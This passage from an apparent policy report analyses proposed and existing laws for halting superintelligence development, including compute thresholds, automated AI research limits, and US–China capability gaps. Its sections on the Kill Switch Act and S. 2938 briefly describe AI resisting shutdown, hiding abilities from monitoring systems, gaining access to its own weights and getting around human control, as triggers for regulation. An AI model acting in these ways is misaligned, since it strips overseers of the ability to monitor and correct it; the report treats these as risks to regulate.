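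A corporate lawyer who has worked for technology companies argues that a ban has to list things people can check in advance. The 1994 American ban on semi-automatic weapons did so by naming particular models and features, and magazines that held more than ten rounds. The lawyer expects companies to instruct their own lawyers to find out what a ban still allows. If a ban forbids only a system that could overthrow the state, those lawyers can truthfully advise that nobody has shown the next model to be one, and they can say the same about the model after that.

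The weapons ban also shows that a specific definition can be evaded. Manufacturers removed some of the listed features, such as bayonet mounts, and went on selling very similar rifles.

Others reply that no wording will stop a company determined to get around it. To prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, governments control the materials, impose sanctions and have sometimes bombed the facilities, rather than relying on precise legal wording. That may be the right model for a hostile state, but a government that wants to imprison a company director at home still needs an offence that a jury can understand.

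ControlAI's draft avoids much of the problem because its recklessness offence and suspension notices can apply before anyone finishes building a superintelligence. A suspension notice requires only a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction. In the example, the Home Secretary could issue one in July, or in January if a whistleblower revealed the plan.

Proving that a company intended to build superintelligence would be hard, even though some companies say publicly that this is their goal. They usually mean a machine that is smarter than people and does what people tell it, but under the UK draft the prosecutor would have to show that they meant to build something able to defeat the authorities. The prosecutor could argue that any machine that intelligent would be able to do so, whatever its makers wanted. The jury would then have to choose between experts who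 disagreed about what an unbuilt machine could do.

### Whether the US ban covers models already on sale

AI only had to match humans across a broad range of tasks to meet the test in Sanders and Casar's original summary. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a new model, Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A model that qualified as AGI would clearly have met the summary's test.

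Under the bill they introduced later that month, now numbered S. 5493, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence, according to Stan. Whether today's models do so depends on which humans a court compares them with. A frontier model probably beats the average adult at most written work, since few people can draft a contract, translate Korean and debug a database. It probably doesn't yet beat the best specialist in most fields, though it would in some. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, since a model would score much better on exam papers than on a list that included running a restaurant or calming a frightened patient.

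The bill's list of precursors may matter more than the definition of superintelligence. As Reason reports, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them, and bans companies from using such a system internally. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another, the ability to deceive people, could cover almost any chatbot, because a user can ask it to write a convincing lie.

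When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, their press release said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the list. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, bases its argument that the ban would cover existing AI on the sponsors' statements. A company on trial could dispute them and say that its model only helps human researchers. But unless Congress exempted existing models, a company that sold a frontier model in 2026 would be taking a serious legal risk, because the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

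US courts might find the bill's phrase "could lead to" too vague. They can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it prohibits. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people previously convicted of crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had been unable to agree which crimes those were. They would find it at least as hard to agree which abilities could lead to superintelligence.

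"Greatly accelerate" is also vague, but a legislature could replace it with a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic has done this in its safety policy. Under that policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

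METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has tried to measure this inside Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently" do so.

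METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At 1.3 times, Anthropic would be well below its threshold, and a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the threshold had been crossed. The study also took months and needed unusual access to the company. A numerical threshold of this kind would therefore work better as a trigger for a regulator to stop a project than as the definition of a crime.

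### Whether Claude Opus 5.5 would break the UK rule

The UK draft, which avoids the word "greatly", forbids aiming to have AI do a substantial part of AI research without enough human direction. A recent experiment is a good test of what this prohibition covers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. AI efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

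Suppose researchers ran the same experiment in Britain under ControlAI's draft, which lists designing experiments as one of its activities. The model would also have to have "material autonomy", which has two parts. First, the AI must determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research, as Opus 5.5 did. Second, it must do so without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. People set the eight tasks, but the model chose the experiments, so the experiment would meet both parts unless someone approved each design in advance.

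The draft forbids the objective of enabling AI to do research, so the researchers' best defence would be that their aim was to measure how well it could. A company that used the same arrangement to improve its next model wouldn't have that defence. But the distinction is shaky, because measuring how well AI does research requires letting it do some, and the draft has no express exemption for testing. It would be bad if a law against automated research stopped people from finding out how close such research was. Parliament could prevent this by licensing evaluators.

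If a person had approved each experiment before it ran, the same work would not count as automated AI research. Requiring approval could slow a company down a lot, because research could go no faster than people could review the experiments. If a model proposed 300 experiments a day and a researcher spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 50 hours, a full day's work for about six people. This limit matters because automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who work on frontier AI today, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

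Reviewers might not read carefully, however. When the draft defines precursor skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Its definition of automated research has no such wording, so clicking "approve" on a hundred designs at once might count as human involvement. The definition also doesn't specify whether a "material stage" is a single experiment or a whole project. And if a model chooses experiments better than the experts do, a reviewer will rarely have a good reason to overrule it. Parliament could require reviewers to record why they approved each stage, which would at least show whether they had understood it.

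The published draft also contains some slips that a defence lawyer could exploit. The clause defining material autonomy refers to itself instead of the definition it is meant to explain, and the clause on fines for ignoring precautions cites the wrong subsection.

Some current work at AI companies would probably be illegal. According to AISI, AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That would be legal if people approved the methods first. But in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, and judging the results afterwards isn't the same as approving the plan. GovAI notes Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. High-level supervision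 sounds looser than approval before every stage, so up to about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development might be criminal if it took place in Britain.

### Complaints that the rule is too strict or too weak

Some critics think a ban on AI that improves AI is too burdensome. AI tools are now part of ordinary software engineering, and an AI company that had to give them up would struggle to do even safety research. Others think it is too weak. Many improvements come from small steps that a person could direct one at a time, and a company could use methods that someone else's AI discovered abroad.

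The broad rule in ControlAI's brief on a new regulator is open to the first complaint. The approval test in ControlAI's UK draft addresses that complaint but strengthens the second, because a company could automate nearly everything except the approvals.

The draft's answer to the second complaint is that other measures support the research rule. Its required precautions, recklessness offence and emergency powers would still apply even if a person approved every experiment. The research rule mainly has to keep progress slow enough for those measures to be useful, and it could do that even if some companies found ways around it.

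A law without that support would be weaker. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Reason reports that when asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the full bill. But that bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so Casar would need to write a definition. The UK's approval test is probably the best starting point, provided that approval requires more than clicking a button.

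### How compute thresholds age

A compute limit avoids these arguments about autonomy and intent, but it goes out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A developer could therefore get the same capability next year with a sixth of the computing power. If that continues, the US bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would age like this:

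| Years from now | What 10²⁵ FLOP achieves, in today's terms | Limit needed to block a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |

In two years, a run just under the limit could produce a model about as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, not far below the estimate for Grok 4. In three years, such a run would be equivalent to one today at twice Aguirre's ceiling.

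The rate is uncertain, and Scher and colleagues cite a yearly gain of only threefold. Some new methods may work well only in very large runs, so developers below the limit might benefit less than average. A pause could also slow the discovery of better methods. But even a threefold yearly gain would considerably weaken a fixed limit within a few years.

Large gains can also come from very little extra computing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned through problems before answering. Within about four months, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000, which no limit on the size of training runs would have prevented.

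In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A law that applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a common threshold in ordinary AI regulation, would have missed them. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher. The US bill would have covered any trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

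Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. An outside estimate might therefore justify an inspection, but a government would need the developer's own records to prosecute.

He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, yet calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. This suggests that a limit on individual training runs leaves an important gap, because a company could obey it and still use an enormous number of chips for smaller experiments. A limit on how much of its computing power a company may spend on development, like the one AI Futures Project suggests, would also cover those experiments.

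Legislators could keep the threshold from becoming outdated by letting a regulator lower it, or by writing a yearly reduction into the law. But each reduction would bring smaller computers under the rule. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for three years, 16 H100 chips, which fit into two large servers, could take about a month to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. The regulator would then have to monitor university departments and small companies as well as giant data centres.

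A more practical arrangement would use compute to decide whom to inspect and capability tests to decide what to forbid. The inspection threshold could then stay fairly high for a while, because the most capable models would still tend to come from organisations with the most chips. However, the threshold would gradually miss more small developers. The tests would also have to be good enough to stand up in court.

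### How the same rules might work in China

A rule that works in Britain could fail in a country whose institutions enforce it differently. This matters because ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. One red-team study looked for ways the first phase of *A Narrow Path* could fail in China.

*A Narrow Path* relies on regulators who are independent of politicians. The study predicts that Chinese regulators will face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies at once, and will make small concessions that add up. It cites the payments company Ant Group's abandoned share sale in 2020 as one sign that regulators may follow political priorities. China already enforces its AI rules in campaigns, strictly at some times and in some places but not others.

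Local officials might also protect AI companies that bring investment and prestige. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to shield their industries from a national plan to reduce air pollution. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

According to the study, companies probably would not police themselves either. It cites Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose internal oversight was too weak to stop its apps from exploiting security flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. It also warns that the national government might lose interest in the rules once China could make enough advanced chips for itself.

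Its main recommendation is to aim for competence and outside checks rather than insist on independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way. The agencies that oversee it are part of Party-led ministries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections alongside them. Stronger central control could also stop local officials from protecting favoured companies, though it would make it easier for the central government to drop the rules.

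The study's evidence comes mostly from other industries, so it can't show how Chinese AI companies would behave under a ban. Some of its criticisms also apply elsewhere. American states compete for data centres with tax breaks, and both the UK draft and the US bill leave enforcement to politicians. But the pollution case is a serious warning for any country whose ban depends on China's. In 2013 China had a national plan to clean up its air, and on paper it appeared to cover Hebei's factories.

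## How far existing AI laws go towards a halt

The EU, South Korea, China and several American states already regulate the developers of powerful AI models, and bills in the US Congress would go further. The laws in force mostly require companies to assess risks and tell officials or the public about them. None of them bans superintelligence or makes a company get permission before a training run.

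### The EU's rules for the largest models

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before its training ends.

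The developer must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. New models have had to meet these requirements since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Commission supervises developers through its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

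Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model and, if necessary, make the developer restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. But the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run, and its powers depend on a link to the EU market. If an American company trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research there, the Commission could probably do nothing.

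Two features of the Act would suit a halt. The Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it, and can apply the rules to a smaller model with comparable abilities. Legislators could also turn the notice into a training licence fairly easily, by requiring companies to submit it before they start training and wait for approval.

### Disclosure laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

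California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large company's failure to follow its own framework. If a framework promised to stop training at a certain level of danger, the state could penalise the company for continuing. This partly meets Sanders and Casar's aim of making companies' promises binding. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, and no state official can order it to stop training.

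New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

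Illinois has since enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Supporters of a halt see that speed as a reason against this approach, since a report about a dangerous model may arrive too late to be useful.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety rules for the most powerful models apply to those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is less than the cost of running 1,000 H100 chips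 for a day. The government promised at least a year's grace before it imposed any fines.

China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and have no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment deals largely with content, including political content. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

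A separate set of Chinese rules does apply to research. Since December 2023, ethics committees have had to review some sensitive science and technology projects, and outside experts must then review the riskiest ones again. Projects that need this second review include the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health. This is closer to requiring permission before training than anything in the American state laws, though the committees usually belong to the organisations doing the research.

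### A testing bill in the US Senate

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025, but it has not become law. According to a summary on the legislation website Congress Docket, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

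Companies could train any model they liked, and the ban on release would not cover models they kept internal. This is a serious gap for a halt, because a company could use such a model to automate its research.

S. 2938 is unusual in preparing for stricter law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a system of federal oversight, covering licensing and the monitoring of hardware and computing power. The bill's programme would also propose options for government control, including nationalisation, and help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, outperform humans across domains and potentially modify itself to get around human control.

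### A power to shut models down

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents.

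The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The incidents that could lead to an order include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
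- an AI hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system
- an AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights

A company could appeal, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying it could cost $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights for investigators, whereas the US superintelligence bill, according to its original summary, would require a superintelligence to be destroyed.

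The bill focuses on models in use and doesn't mention stopping a training run. It also excludes incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The department might therefore have had no power to respond to the incident Lieu cited when he introduced the bill.

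In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House from January.

### The federal draft on state laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the draft would block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would face federal disclosure rules and outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million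 a day.

The draft would have prevented California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, from banning superintelligence or requiring licences for training runs within its borders. If Congress were unwilling to act, a Californian law might be the best alternative to a federal one.

In July Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft's rules on frontier AI with a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has a narrower block on state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, audits or incident reports. The sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state ban on training isn't on that list, so it might survive, though companies would probably argue in court that it conflicted with the federal system.

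Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act also includes a power to stop development. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be criminal.

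This is the strongest power to stop AI development in any of these laws and bills, but it would be a clumsy way to enforce a general halt. The Secretary would have to show that a particular model could soon contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The government would need about 20 final orders, each open to challenge in court, to keep one model at each of five companies suspended for a year.

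The bill went to two House committees. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, was asking for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules, but by late November there was no bill text. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

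### One training run under each law

The company in the earlier example, which wants to train a model using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in Europe. It would then have to test the model and reduce its risks, but it could start training without waiting for a reply.

The run would use half the compute set by the Californian, New York and South Korean thresholds, so it would create no new duties there unless later fine-tuning took the total above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also fall below the thresholds in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. China would require an assessment and registration only if the company offered the public there a service that could influence opinion.

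The Kill Switch Act is harder to apply because its threshold is in dollars, at $100 million. At full speed, the run would take one H100 chip about 14 million hours and cost $35 million at $2.50 an hour. Chips often achieve less than half their top speed in training, so the real cost might be closer to $90 million. The bill refers to the computing power used to develop a system, which could include experiments before the main run, and these might take the total past $100 million. If cloud computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more of it, so larger runs will fall below the threshold.

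A training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed every FLOP threshold in these laws and bills, but the company training the model could still begin without anyone's permission.

The revenue thresholds leave another gap. A start-up could spend billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence without selling anything. It would avoid the heaviest duties under California's and New York's laws, and the Kill Switch Act altogether. It would also avoid the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which applies only to companies with revenue above $50 million over three years. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend its work under that Act.

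### What the laws leave out

The table compares these laws and bills with the main elements of a first phase.

| | **Ban on superintelligence** | **Licence before training** | **Compute registry** | **Limit on automated AI research** | **Power to stop** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | No | No; notice to the Commission | No; list of models with systemic risk | No | Can remove a model from the EU market |
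| **California, SB 53** | No | No | No | No; reports on risks from internal use | No |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No | No | No | No | No |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | No | No | No | No | Can order a company to stop a violation |
| **China's AI rules** | No | No; ethics review of some research | No; register of algorithms | No | Can suspend a public service |
| **S. 2938** (bill) | No | No; testing programme | No; recommendations on monitoring | No | Can penalise release without compliance |
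| **AI Kill Switch Act** (bill) | No | No | No | No | Can shut down a model after an incident |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | No | No | No; register of large developers | No; reports on risks from internal use | Can suspend development for up to 90 days at a time |

The most important gap is probably the lack of any limit on automated AI research, because many supporters of a halt fear this work most. Most of these laws and bills apply mainly to what a company releases, but a company can automate its research without releasing anything.

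The missing compute registry would be easier to add. Governments could start with the companies that already have to identify themselves to regulators, and require their cloud providers to report how much computing power each company rents. The registry would still miss any developer that had not identified itself.

Governments can sometimes use older laws instead of AI laws, as the Trump administration did when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models. None of the American state AI laws would have allowed that. But export controls govern who may have access to a technology, so they are a poor basis for stopping an American company from developing it with American staff.

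### Whether disclosure laws help or hinder a halt

Disclosure laws could make a later halt much easier. A regulator that receives incident reports learns which companies are close to dangerous capabilities and hires people who can understand the evidence. Legislators also settle definitions that a stricter law can reuse. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model, which is when a training ban would need to apply.

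Some supporters of a ban evidently see no conflict. ControlAI also backs the Kill Switch Act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The FRONTIER Act is encouraging for them too, because its two sponsors went from disclosure and audits in their June draft to a power to suspend development about a month later.

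A law that falls short of a halt could make continued development look safe and satisfy the public demand for action. This happened to some extent with nuclear testing. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States banned tests everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been a major source of public anger. But the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, and governments didn't agree on a text for a complete ban until 1996. That ban has still not come into force.

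Congress also passes few AI laws, so supporters of a halt may not get many chances. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covered dozens of bills in August but listed only one as enacted, a law on sexual images published without consent. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

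California's experience suggests that disclosure laws don't always displace stricter ones. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law. Since the stricter bill had already failed, the alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all.

The details of a law matter more than whether it is mainly about disclosure. Parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would make a later halt harder. The regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the limit would need to fall as algorithms improve. Outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expected its next model to cure cancer could use that standard to justify a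 very large risk.

The bill would also make its suspension orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless Congress later passed a ban, a president who wanted a general pause on those grounds would have to impose it one developer at a time.

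## How much delay one country's halt would buy

None of these laws would stop a company from trying to build superintelligence. If a country did pass a ban that stopped every developer within its borders, companies elsewhere would carry on, so the ban would probably only delay superintelligence. The length of the delay would depend on how far behind those companies were when the ban started and how fast they advanced afterwards.

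### Where companies build frontier AI

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build nearly all frontier AI. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports that they dominated the top ten of a late 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 12th with 47. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier of its Capabilities Index between 2023 and early 2026 came from the United States.

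Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), but China has many more developers just behind the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An American ban could therefore halt frontier development by stopping a few companies, while a Chinese ban would have to reach dozens.

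Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. American companies also design most of the best chips, but rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make them. China's own output is small. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, cites an analysis of company plans that found that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Chinese companies also use American chips, some of which they get through loopholes in the controls.

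### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by finding when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) used a statistical method from school exams to estimate how able each model was and how hard each task was. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's result is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained for.

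The Decoder cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's data showed the gap widening while Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. But CAISI's next major test, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favorable to China. It found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American one from December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months.

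In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, with American models on two indexes. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to AI agents and short coding tasks, and four to five months behind on Epoch AI's, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test.

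These figures describe the past, but a government considering a halt needs a forecast of how long Chinese companies would take to reach today's American frontier. scaling01 made one by extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers until they reached the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The central estimates were 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months. The Mythos score was also an estimate, because Epoch AI hadn't published one.

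Some reports say the gap between American and Chinese AI has almost gone. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that it has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference at about 3% in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464, which under the standard formula for such ratings means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. These ratings don't show how many months one country is behind the other, or which model is better at work that most voters couldn't judge.

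The gap also varies by subject. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. AI research matters more for superintelligence, but most of these tests cover other subjects.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests the gap may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. The Artificial Analysis ranking is weaker evidence, because the company made its tests harder in October and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁 thinks the new tests are better because they include more realistic engineering and scientific work.

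| | **Evidence** | **Estimated gap** |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | Models released from 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| **CAISI, May 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| **CAISI, July 2026** | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| **scaling01, July 2026** | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4 to 5 months looking back, almost 9 looking forward |
| **AI Futures Project, August 2026** | The group's own judgement | 4 to 8 months, but about a year to catch up if the US halted |
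| **Ahmed, November 2026** | News analysis | Up to 9 months |

Six months is still a reasonable figure for rough calculations, though it could easily be off by three months either way.

### Turning a gap into a delay

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a US pause alone would give a delay of around six months, and that a US–China halt without worldwide enforcement would give a couple of years. They cite data from Artificial Analysis for both figures, and in effect assume that whoever is behind keeps advancing at the leader's pace.

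That assumption makes a large difference, as a simple model shows. The model is only illustrative. Suppose the leading country is *T* months from superintelligence at its current pace. The follower trails by *L* months, and after the leader halts it advances at a fraction *r* of the leader's old pace. The follower has *T* + *L* months of work left at the leader's pace, so it needs (*T* + *L*)/*r* months. Without the halt, the leader would have finished in *T* months. The delay is therefore:

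(*T* + *L*)/*r* − *T*

If superintelligence is 24 months away and the follower trails by six, the delay is six months when the follower matches the leader's pace (*r* = 1). If the follower advances at three-quarters of that pace, superintelligence arrives in 40 months instead of 24, a delay of 16 months. The table shows other cases, all with a six-month gap.

| **Follower's pace (*r*)** | **Leader 12 months away** | **Leader 24 months away** | **Leader 48 months away** |
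|---|---|---|---|
| **1.1** | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| **1** | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| **0.75** | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| **0.5** | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |

In the 24-month case, a gap of nine months instead of six adds only three months to the delay if the follower keeps the leader's pace. Keeping the six-month gap but slowing the follower to three-quarters of that pace adds ten months. When the follower is slower, an earlier halt produces a longer delay, because the follower has more work left to do at the slower pace. But if the follower sped up by a quarter after the leader stopped, the delay would disappear.

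The model assumes a steady pace, although AI that automates research could speed the follower up sharply near the end. It also assumes that the leader never resumes and the follower never stops.

AI Futures Project says domestic rules could buy at most a year or so. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, which implies that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace. At half the pace, the model gives a delay of 36 months. The estimates differ because the 36 months apply if the US stays stopped while China overtakes it and builds superintelligence by itself, whereas the group expects the US to speed up again once China draws level.

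### What sets the follower's pace

Past progress suggests that Chinese developers can roughly match the American pace. If they had advanced only three-quarters as fast since 2023, they would have fallen about nine months further behind in three years. In Epoch AI's data, the gap has gone up and down but has not grown steadily.

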